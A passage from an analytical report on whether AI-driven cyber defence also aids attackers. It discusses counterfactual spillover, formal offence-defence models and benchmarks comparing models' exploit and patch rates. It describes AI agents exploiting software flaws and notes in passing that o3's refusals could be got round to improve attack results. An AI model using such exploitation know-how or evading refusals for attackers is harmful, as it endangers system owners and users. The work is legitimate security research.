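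Defenders also produce useful training data. When security engineers correct a model's repairs, they record its mistakes, and the developer may be able to train on that record if the contract allows it. The engineers' test environments may be even more valuable. To check whether an AI can repair software, engineers collect broken programs and write automated tests for the repairs. A developer could use the same programs and tests to train a general model to program. In biology, defensive data can help attackers directly. Esvelt has criticised well-meaning researchers who wanted to find animal viruses capable of causing pandemics and publish a list of them, ranked by threat, with their genomes.

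Published methods spread further than the tools themselves. If a team publishes a way to make an existing model search large programs more reliably, attackers can apply it to their own model, and AI companies can apply it to work unrelated to security. Nielsen thinks that openly available know-how matters more than whether a particular model is open. He mentions San Francisco's AI parties and group houses, and California's laws on non-compete agreements, which leave engineers free to take what they know to a rival.

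People who do defensive work also take their skills elsewhere. Most who leave a security project will probably join ordinary technology companies, some of which build frontier models. In rare cases, a defensive researcher may use those skills in an attack. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. In 2008 the FBI announced that it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped investigate the attacks. If the FBI was right, the government's defensive programme had given him the training and the materials.

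The political cover that defensive projects give AI companies is harder to measure. Nielsen argues that shared belief is the most valuable accelerant of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as a person. He thinks that becoming as unpopular as the Vietnam War would considerably delay AGI. Successful defensive projects make AI more popular, and companies can cite them when politicians propose limits. He uses "safetywashing" to mean companies' attempts to look more responsible about safety than they are.

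A defensive project can also alarm other countries. According to the Oxford thesis *Dual-use security dilemma and the U.S.-China AI technology race*, states respond competitively when they struggle to tell a technology's benign uses from its harmful ones. An American project to find flaws in American software might look to China like preparation for an attack, and China might then speed up its own research.

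### What would have happened anyway

A defender can reply that all this would happen without her. That is convincing for a volunteer who uses a model that millions of people already pay for, but less so for all defensive customers together. A company decides how much to spend on its next model partly based on total demand, so their combined purchases affect that spending even though no single purchase does.

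The argument is weaker still for people who build something new. Nielsen accepts that simple inventions may be close to inevitable, but argues that the number of possible designs grows exponentially as technology advances. Almost all possible technologies will never exist, so people's ideas and institutions must affect which ones do. For instance, opposition to nuclear power plausibly prevented or delayed some types of reactor with large commercial potential. Nielsen also thinks that people who justify work on AGI by asking what would happen if China did it first have already given up much of their agency.

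Most defensive projects should be compared with a similar project finished later, rather than with no project at all. If one team doesn't build a patching tool, another may build a similar one three months later. In that case, the first team's tool adds only three months of protection and three months of spillover into general AI progress. A developer who dismisses a project's harms as inevitable therefore can't claim its full benefit, unless there is some reason why the harms would have happened anyway and the benefits would not.

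### A rule for adding up the effects

The following rule is this report's own:

net effect = defensive gain − offensive spillover − weight × general-capability spillover

Each term includes only the difference from what would have happened anyway. In this example, the defensive gain is the number of serious break-ins that a project prevents in a year, and the offensive spillover is the number it causes. The general-capability spillover is the number of months by which the project brings general AI progress forward. The weight is the number of break-ins that someone would accept to avoid bringing that progress forward by one month. A person who thinks faster progress is good would use a negative weight.

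The numbers in this example are invented. A patching tool built on an existing model prevents 100 break-ins, but other tools would have prevented 40 of them, so its gain is 60. A frontier training run produces a new general model, which its developer justifies by the need for defence. If nobody else would have trained a similar model for a year, the new model prevents 1,200 break-ins and causes 600.

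| Project and what would have happened without it | Defensive gain | Offensive spillover | Months of general progress | Net effect, weight 10 | Net effect, weight 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patching tool; other tools would have done part of the work | 60 | 10 | 0.01 | 49.9 | 49 |
| Frontier run; nobody else would have trained such a model for a year | 1,200 | 600 | 12 | 480 | −600 |
| Frontier run; another company would have done the same a month later | 100 | 50 | 1 | 40 | −50 |
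| Frontier run; as above, but it also provokes rivals to speed up | 100 | 50 | 6 | −10 | −550 |
| Frontier run; a rival would have released an equal model the same day, with less help for defenders | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The patching tool's net effect is positive at both weights and would become negative only at a weight above 5,000, because the tool does so little to advance general AI. This fits the view that level 1 involves hardly any tension, provided that the spillover is that small.

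If no other developer would have done the frontier run for a year, the run looks excellent at a weight of 10 and terrible at 100. If another company would have done the same thing a month later, every term shrinks to a twelfth of its size, but the break-even weight is still 50. So the argument that someone else would build it anyway cannot turn a bad project into a good one when having another developer reduces the benefits and harms equally.

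Considering what would have happened without the run changes the verdict when it affects the terms unequally. If the run provokes rivals, it is harmful even at the lower weight. If an equally strong model would have appeared on the same day anyway, the developer adds nothing to general progress and can take credit for any extra help it gives defenders. Frontier developers' argument for racing depends on something close to this case, where a rival is about to release an equally strong model and would treat defenders worse.

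The weight is at least as hard to agree on as the counterfactual. Nielsen compared a tax on dangerous AI with the price that American governments put on the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. That price was roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden, even though scientists can measure the emissions. He expects the danger of an AI system to be much harder to price, and he thinks the right tax on one that could wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited. An unlimited weight would be useless in this rule, because it would rule out the volunteer's subscription as well as the frontier run. Anyone who wants to permit the subscription but forbid the run must choose a finite weight and defend it.

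Reasoning alone can't supply these numbers or show whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen compares the dispute to the early twentieth-century one over climate change, when the leading scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Researchers began to develop satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s. AI researchers can already test how closely skill at repairing software correlates with skill at breaking into it, and whether an ability that developers remove from a model stays removed. Finding out what a rival company would have done is much harder, because its managers may not know, and if they do, they have reasons to mislead others.

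## Formal models of attackers and defenders who both improve

A defensive project might help attackers as much as defenders. In mathematical models, mostly of software security, such equal improvement leaves the number of successful attacks about the same only in special cases. In some models it helps attackers at first and defenders later, and in others attackers keep the advantage.

### Searching a fixed stock of flaws

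Some older definitions of the offence-defence balance assume that it stays the same when both sides increase their spending in proportion. The security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones described the balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this implies $6 million would exactly offset $2 million, which need not be true. For example, a country that can afford a wall along only half its border gains little from it, because invaders will go round. If both sides double their spending, the country can finish the wall, and the same ratio of spending now favours the defender.

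Their software model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker and defender put in enough effort to find A and D of them. The expected number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share that the defender missed. It simplifies by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left.

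When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can exploit nearly every flaw it finds. As they search more, they find more of the same flaws, and once the defender has found them all, the attacker has none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that defensive searching achieves little because attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find. In the model, he is right as long as both sides find only a small share of the flaws.

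The pattern still holds when Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for diminishing returns or for some overlap in the flaws the two sides tend to find. Overlap helps the defender. If both sides rented the same AI model and it always found the same flaws, the defender would find every flaw the attacker found. For this reason, they considered the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

### A worked example

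In an invented example of the same model, a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find a random fraction f of them, and the developer immediately repairs everything the defender finds. The number of flaws open to attack is then 100 × f × (1 − f).

If repairs reach only half of all installations, the average number of open flaws per installation becomes 100 × f × (1 − 0.5f).

| Fraction each side finds | Open flaws, repairs reach everyone | Open flaws, repairs reach half |
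|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 50 |

If repairs reach everyone, the middle stage is the most dangerous, because better tools on both sides raise exposure from 9 flaws to 25 before lowering it. Observers would conclude that AI favours attackers if they saw only the rise, or defenders if they saw only the fall.

If repairs reach a share p of installations, exposure peaks at f = 1/(2p). Since f can't exceed 1, exposure never falls if p is half or less. Once both sides have found every flaw, 100 × (1 − p) flaws remain open on the average installation, or 10 if repairs reach 90% of installations.

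A head start also makes a large difference. If the defender finds 0.9 of the flaws while the attacker still finds 0.5, only 5 are open. When the attacker catches up, exposure rises to 9, still well below the initial 25. If the attacker gets the better tool first, 45 flaws are open in the meantime. So who gets the tool first matters even if the two sides end up equal, which supports d/acc's interest in the order of inventions. But when repairs reach only half of the installations, the same head start reduces exposure only from 37.5 to 27.5. Field evidence is needed to establish how long real head starts last and how quickly people install repairs.

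### Getting the repairs installed

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) model the race that begins afterwards, when the flaw becomes public. Defenders have to write and install a patch, while attackers have to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw.

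Lohn and Jackson took the delays in their model from earlier studies. About 78% of flaws already have a patch when they become public, so the model covers the other 22%. Developers write most of those patches fairly quickly, but installation is slow, and half of the machines are still unpatched after about 100 days. Lohn and Jackson multiply the share of unpatched machines by the chance that an exploit exists, and find that the share of machines attackers can exploit peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

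They then speed up one step at a time. If defenders could write patches instantly, little would change, because writing them was not the main delay. Every machine would be exposed at the start if attackers could write exploits instantly. Installing patches five times faster helps more than writing them faster, and it would greatly shorten the exposure even if attackers had instant exploits.

AI might speed up the writing of both exploits and patches. According to CSET's *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a one-page summary of the research, making both instant would leave 30% more systems exposed on day 100 than today. Attackers would gain more because they now have to wait for someone to write the exploit, while defenders mostly wait for people to install the patch. For d/acc, this means that an AI that writes patches is less valuable than measures that get patches installed, such as automatic updates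 and software that people can restart without disrupting a hospital ward.

Lohn and Jackson say there is too much uncertainty for precise projections, and they mainly want to get people to state their assumptions. Their data also predate attackers' use of capable AI. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against newly public flaws in the PaperCut software, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents and got its own code running on a victim's machine in under four hours. At least in that case, the time to write an exploit was already close to the model's extreme case.

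### When the flaws keep coming

In the worked example, defenders eventually win because the flaws run out. Real programs have a finite number of flaws at any moment, but that number may be too large to matter. In a separate model, Lohn and Jackson write the rate of discovery after t weeks as:

R = C × t^(−α)

C is roughly the starting rate, and α determines how quickly that rate falls. A simple fuzzer, a program that bombards software with random inputs to make it crash, starts at an estimated 86 flaws a week. But its α is between 2 and 4, so it finds almost nothing after a few months. People who report flaws to companies for a reward start at about 6 a week with an α of 0.4, so they would still find about 1.2 a week after a year and one every two weeks after ten years.

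AI could therefore get better at finding flaws in two ways. A faster searcher lets developers remove more easy flaws before they release a program, which helps defenders. A more creative searcher, with a lower α, keeps finding flaws for years in software that people already use. That could help attackers more, since each discovery starts another race to install a patch. Lohn and Jackson accept that the flaws must run out someday, but human searchers show no sign of reaching that point.

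*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organisation whose new code keeps adding flaws and whose staff can repair only a limited number at a time. If usable discoveries arrive faster than staff can make repairs, the backlog grows, and staff get worse at picking out the urgent flaws. In simulations of 260 connected systems, making discovery up to ten times faster left more systems compromised.

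He also compared two remedies at eight times normal speed, in a network with a few highly connected hubs. Doubling repair capacity reduced a score for compromised systems, weighted by importance, to 0.66. Weakening the links between systems by 60% reduced it only to 0.83, and doing both reduced it to 0.62. These figures don't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that separating systems in such networks can limit the spread of an attack better than faster repair. The model also makes discovery look worse than it is, because in the model a flaw can harm the organisation only after it is discovered. In reality, an attacker with a good search tool can exploit flaws the organisation doesn't know about.

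Cosandal and colleagues directly test what happens when attackers and defenders improve equally. In their model, new flaws appear steadily, and defenders take time to discover each one, after which it joins a repair queue. Meanwhile, attackers who know of a flaw attract others. The average number of break-ins per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows at a lower rate than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare repair capacity. In the starting case, the attacker growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the spare repair capacity is 0.20, and the average flaw leads to 34 break-ins.

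The researchers then let AI double both sides' abilities. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20, which is more than enough. But discovery rises only to 0.50, while the attacking crowd's growth reaches 0.55. The average number of break-ins becomes infinite because a few flaws stay hidden long enough to attract huge numbers of attackers. The world has a finite number of computers, so this result is better read as a warning than as a forecast. The average is also finite in the other version of the model, in which attackers gradually lose interest. The researchers chose the parameters rather than estimating them from data.

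The calculation is still useful because it shows that, in this model, equal improvement by attackers and defenders may not be neutral if any other rate stays the same. In the doubled case, attackers arrive twice as fast but each one leaves at the old rate, so the crowd's growth more than triples. Defenders would have to become more than 2.2 times as fast to keep up with a doubling of attack. If every rate doubled, including the rates at which new flaws appear and attackers leave, the same events would happen in half the time and the average would still be 34.

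### The historical record

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that such shifts are rare in practice. He notes that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s without giving hackers or defenders a decisive advantage. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly as fast as the economy and the part of it that is online. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. He also cites a graph of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013, which shows large swings but almost no long-run trend.

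His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier also makes it harder for attackers to defend what they have. He allows that AI might be different, or that there might be a threshold nobody has reached yet, but he thinks anyone who says so needs a lot of evidence.

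*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, grants that the lack of a trend may indicate some form of stability. But it objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people fight and what they fight about. The graph also uses a logarithmic scale, on which each step is a multiple of the last, so large changes look small. Other readers pointed out that even if the balance between states is stable, a lone killer can now kill far more people than before. A lone killer also has little to defend, so Tabarrok's explanation applies less well to the people d/acc's biodefence is meant to stop.

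Another reply, offered tentatively, is that some defensive steps take a fixed amount of human time. Suppose attackers need 40 days to write an exploit, while defenders need 25 days of technical work and 5 days for managers to approve the repair. Defenders finish 10 days ahead. If AI makes all the technical work ten times faster, attackers need 4 days and defenders need 7.5, so attackers finish first even though both sides have the same AI. The approval delay hardly mattered while the technical work was slow, so centuries of stability wouldn't reveal it. These numbers are invented too, but the same mechanism breaks neutrality in Cosandal and colleagues' model. It favours defenders instead when attackers have to wait for people.

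### Biology and persuasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe give three conditions under which growth on both sides should eventually favour defenders. A full defence at any one point must stop an attack there, defenders who spend enough must be able to cover every point, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile, an average of 5 out of 10 missiles get through against 10 interceptors, and 50 out of 100 get through against 100, so the number of hits rises as both sides add weapons.

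They leave pathogen attacks and phishing to future work. There is good reason to doubt that the flaw-finding example applies to either. A program has a fixed text, and a good repair permanently removes a flaw from every machine that installs it, but nobody can send such a repair to the human body. An attacker might design a new virus instead of searching a fixed list, while each vaccine needs testing, manufacture and delivery, and its protection may fade. Some biological defences, such as air filters, avoid this problem because they don't depend on identifying the threat.

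There is no fixed stock of misleading messages either, so fact-checkers can't work through them until none are left, and a person who sees through one may believe the next. The closest model of persuasion is Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick employees into letting them in. Lohn and Jackson multiply the chance that at least one employee falls for a message by the chance that no person or filter reports any of the messages.

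In the baseline, each employee has a 3% chance of falling for a message, and the filter catches 1% of messages. The attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of an undetected break-in. If AI writes messages as well as a person who has studied the target, the success rate per message rises to 30%, and nine messages give an 84% chance. The filter would then have to catch 25% of messages to bring the chance back to 28%. Defenders never finish fixing everything, so the result depends on whether message writing or the filter improves faster.

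### Factors outside the equations

In the worked example, a single fraction f stands for everything that determines how well a side does. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* lists six factors that could affect f. Raw capability raises f for anyone who can use the model, and access determines who can use it. Safeguards such as refusals can lower the attacker's f more than the defender's, but attackers may be able to remove them if the model is adaptable, meaning easy to modify. The method of release affects how fast the model spreads, and therefore how long a head start lasts. The last factor is the social and political setting, including regulation and tension between countries.

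These factors also affect one another. In the paper's disinformation example, an easily modified model lets propagandists remove its filters but also lets defenders update their detectors quickly. According to the paper, attackers will probably often have the easier task, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The paper doesn't quantify these effects, and it recommends research on how to measure each factor.

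In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For instance, attackers need only one success and face less bureaucracy, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. After considering how AI might change each argument, he concluded that cybersecurity is too varied for a single answer. A single number can also hide trade-offs. A change might reduce the number of attacks while increasing the damage from each, so whether it favours defenders depends on which of these people care about.

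*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* criticises defensive acceleration, arguing that technologies have no fixed offence-defence balance and that peace depends mainly on statecraft. It still describes some defensive acceleration in AI and biotechnology as very promising, if done carefully and on a large enough scale. The criticism is strongest for rival states, which respond to each other's weapons, and weaker for a hospital that installs software patches, since criminals are unlikely to see this as a threat.

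Models can show which conditions make equal improvement safe or dangerous, but researchers need data to tell which conditions hold. For software, they would need to know how much the two sides' discoveries overlap, how many machines receive repairs, which delays AI can't shorten, and what share of the flaws people have found. That share is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a complete list of flaws. Researchers can roughly estimate the total with a method used to count wild animals. If two teams each find 50 flaws and 25 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 25, or 100. But this assumes that the searches are independent. Two AI tools with similar training may find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the estimate too low and the software look safer than it is.

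## Tests of attack and defence skill in the same models

In the formal models, attackers and defenders have separate levels of skill, and researchers work out what happens as both rise. When the two sides use the same AI, researchers can measure both skills by testing it on exploiting flaws and on repairing them. If the two scores always rise together, it will be hard to build a better AI defender without also building a better attacker, but if one sometimes rises without the other, a developer may be able to improve one skill and hold back the other.

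### Three tasks on the same flaws

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested both skills on the same software. They took 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, for which the finders had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. They then gave AI agents, meaning models that can run commands and edit files by themselves, three kinds of task:

- Detect. The agent gets the code with no hint about the flaw. It must find one and write a working attack.
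- Exploit. The agent gets a description of the flaw and must write an attack that achieves a stated result.
- Patch. The agent gets a description and must change the code so that the researchers' own attack fails and the program still passes its normal checks.

One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a logged-in user could delete another organisation's project just by sending a deletion request. The repair added one condition to a database command, so that it deleted a project only if the user's organisation owned it. Exploiting the flaw and repairing it both depend on noticing the same missing check, which illustrates Nielsen's point that deep understanding is dual use.

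Each agent had up to three attempts. Some ran inside coding programs made by OpenAI or Anthropic, and others had only a basic set-up for typing commands.

| Model and set-up | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3, OpenAI's coding program | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's coding program | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's coding program | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
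| o3, basic set-up | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1, basic set-up | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, basic set-up | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, basic set-up | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic set-up | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

The software around a model greatly affects the balance between attack and defence. With OpenAI's coding program, o3 repaired almost twice as many flaws as it exploited, but in the basic set-up it did about equally badly at both. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the file-editing tools in coding programs help with repairs more than with attacks. This is encouraging for d/acc, because it means people can improve defence by building better tools around an existing model. But part of the gap may come from refusals. o3 refused 14.1% of the time in OpenAI's program, compared with 0.37% in the basic set-up, and an attacker who got round the refusals might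 do better than the results in the table.

Tokens for o3 in OpenAI's program cost $123 for detection, $34 for exploitation and $45 for repair. Its repairs were worth $14,152 and its discoveries $3,720, based on the original rewards. Finding unknown flaws was clearly the hardest task for these models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

### Repairs that only look right

BountyBench counted a patch as successful if it stopped one known attack and passed the researchers' checks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch may leave part of the flaw unfixed or break something else. A competition held a few months later gives an idea of how common these problems might be.

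DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competition using the records and code of all seven finalists. Each team's system ran for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects and contained 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws themselves so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

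An input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program, earned up to 2 points. A correct repair earned up to 6, because it saves developers more work. Teams lost points for slow or inaccurate submissions. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Only 31.7% of Theori's patches were correct, and it would have come second without its penalty for inaccuracy.

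These totals are a poor guide to skill. Most of the difference came from systems that stopped working. Two of them probably failed because one large project produced about a terabyte of files and filled their disks. Conventional fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 flaws. Language models helped most when the system had to examine a recent change to the code or produce an input in a complicated format.

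In a follow-up experiment on repair, the reviewers gave two simple agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, an input that triggered each flaw, and security experts read the resulting patches. The experts found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) were wrong, although these had passed every automatic test. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without correcting the mistake that caused it. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The two highest-scoring teams did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

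If BountyBench's successful patches were wrong as often as those of the two simple agents, o3's 90% patching score would fall to between 49% and 56%, close to its 47.5% for exploitation. This is only a rough indication because the flaws and models differ, but it suggests that much of defence's apparent lead could come from lenient grading. Lenient grading is less of a problem for attack scores, because an exploit that takes control of a program has clearly worked.

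The competition also showed that a defender doesn't always need to attack a program to repair it, although in practice repair usually started from at least a crash. Most of the systems wrote a patch only after they had triggered the flaw, and they did badly on flaws that left little trace of where the program had failed. Three systems could attempt patches without triggering the flaw, but their teams restricted this because the patches were riskier. In a program called shadowsocks, however, three teams repaired flaws they had never triggered, because the same mistake recurred throughout one long function and a single patch could correct every instance.

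The seven teams also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted or known about, and patched 12 of them.

### Repair by current models

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) presents a harder repair test. The researchers planted flaws in real open-source projects to make 250 tasks, which cover 185 types of weakness and eight programming languages. The agent learns what the program does and what kinds of attack it faces, but not where the flaws are or how many there are. It has an hour and no internet access. Its patch must block the attacks and leave existing functions intact. The researchers also reviewed their automatic checks by hand, to catch the sort of incomplete repair that was common in the AI Cyber Challenge.

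Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67.1% of the repair tasks on an average attempt, at $1.85 per attempt. Muse Wonder followed at 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 64.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 57.6% at about 4 cents per attempt. With four attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 79.2%, and 230 of the 250 tasks were solved by at least one of the eleven agents.

At DeepSeek's price, a defender with little money, such as a hospital, could have an agent check its code every night, so fairly good repair doesn't depend on paying for the strongest model. But a miss rate of 42% matters more to a defender than to an attacker, who may need only one of the remaining flaws. *CWE-bench* has no attack tasks, so it can't show whether the models that repair best also attack best.

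In another review titled *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared published evidence on four tasks: finding a flaw, proving that it is real, repairing it and checking the repair. They consider only repair to be mainly defensive, since an attacker can use the other three. They report that by October 2025, AI agents had found, proved and repaired flaws in real software without human help. Within months, open-weight models could find and prove flaws with comparable independence. Repairing flaws and checking repairs have the fewest measurements, which makes it harder to tell whether defence is keeping up. The review is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

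### How fast attack skill has grown

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, AISI mainly tested Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

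In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a difference this large between the two versions would occur by chance more than a third of the time if they were equally good. The results on Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment, are stronger evidence of improvement. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version never did. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

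AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the measured or estimated time a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

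The trend is real but hard to measure precisely. Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But just six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the suite can no longer show where they start to fail. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, so the results understate what the models can do. All of these tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, not repairing them, so they don't show whether defensive skill is growing as quickly.

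### From a crash to a working attack

Making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) measures the steps in between, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The AI agent gets the vulnerable program and the official patch, and earns credit for each of 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code it chooses. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flaw and caused a crash, but they couldn't reliably get past V8's inner security barrier.

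*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one succeeded in 2 cases with its own special software. In ExploitGym, a larger test with 898 known flaws and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic employs Cheng and colleagues and ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and his co-author checked the V8 transcripts.

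The lower steps are usually the most useful to a defender. A crash proves the flaw exists and helps locate it, and the AI Cyber Challenge teams needed little more than that to write patches. The upper steps are most useful to an attacker, though a company may also want a full exploit to convince its managers that a flaw is urgent. So a model that can find and repair flaws but can't build complete exploits would be close to what d/acc needs.

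For a short time, there was a model that was better at defence than attack. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts to attack flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test.

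### Where the skill came from

The cause of this jump matters for whether attack and defence skills can be separated. If Anthropic had produced it by training the model on attacks, a more cautious developer could leave that training out. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to have these skills. They attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model substantially better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

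This is a developer's description of its own training, and outsiders can't check it. The word "explicitly" also rules out little, because ordinary programming data is full of bug reports, crashes and corrections, and a model may learn much of what an attacker knows from them without being taught hacking. Anthropic presumably changed many things between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so comparing the two models can't show which changes mattered. Still, the account is plausible, because writing an exploit is a long programming task that requires keeping track of many details and recovering from mistakes.

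If it is right, the fourth level of reliance faces a serious problem. A developer who trains a stronger general model to help defenders will also produce a stronger attacker. Even a company with no interest in security, which only wants a model that programs better, may end up with one that is also better at hacking. People who want to limit AI's offensive skills would therefore have to watch general progress as well as security projects.

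In Anthropic's account, general ability contributes to security skill. But the account does not show that defensive work speeds up general AI, which is the other half of the worry about spillover.

Some evidence also suggests that general models are not always the best choice. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports tests of eight models on five web applications containing 118 flaws. Specialised agents detected more than half of the flaws in each family, about four times as many as general frontier agents. Specialisation could help separate security work from general AI progress, because a better agent doesn't necessarily need a better underlying model. It does much less to separate defence from attack, because the specialised agents follow the methods of penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and a criminal could use the same methods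 without it.

### Testing whether repair is a separate skill

A method from AI safety research could help answer the question more reliably. Ren and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Safetywashing* because they suspected that many safety benchmarks really measured general ability. They combined models' results on many ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score across dozens of models. Many did, so a company could improve its safety results simply by releasing a more capable model. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't by itself make a benchmark good.

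The same procedure would work for cyberdefence:

1. Choose a large set of models and give them all the same tools and the same budget.
2. Build a general capability score from tests that have nothing to do with security.
3. Measure each model's skill at repair and at attack on the same software.
4. Correlate the repair score with the general score.
5. Correlate repair with attack after removing the part of each that general capability predicts.

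Statisticians call the result of the last step a partial correlation. If D is repair, A is attack and G is general capability, and r is the ordinary correlation between two of them, the formula is:

r(D, A, holding G fixed) = (r(D,A) − r(D,G) × r(A,G)) / √((1 − r(D,G)²) × (1 − r(A,G)²))

As an invented example, suppose repair and attack skill each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, and of 0.85 with each other. The partial correlation between them, controlling for general capability, is then only about 0.21, so among equally capable models, those that are better at repair are only slightly better at attack. A developer might therefore be able to specialise a model in repair, although making the model more capable in general would still tend to raise both skills. If the partial correlation were 0.8, the skills would be closely linked even among equally capable models, and specialising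 would look much less promising.

BountyBench's published scores show why models should be compared using the same tools. Across all eight agents, the correlation between exploitation and repair is just 0.12, so the two skills look almost unrelated. Among the five agents in the basic set-up, it is 0.80. The coding programs raised the repair scores so much that they hid the relationship between the models' underlying abilities. Five agents are far too few for a firm conclusion, since the data are consistent with anything from a weak negative correlation to an almost perfect positive one. The scores also don't measure general capability, so they can't be used to calculate the partial correlation.

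### Live defenders, slow repairs and cause

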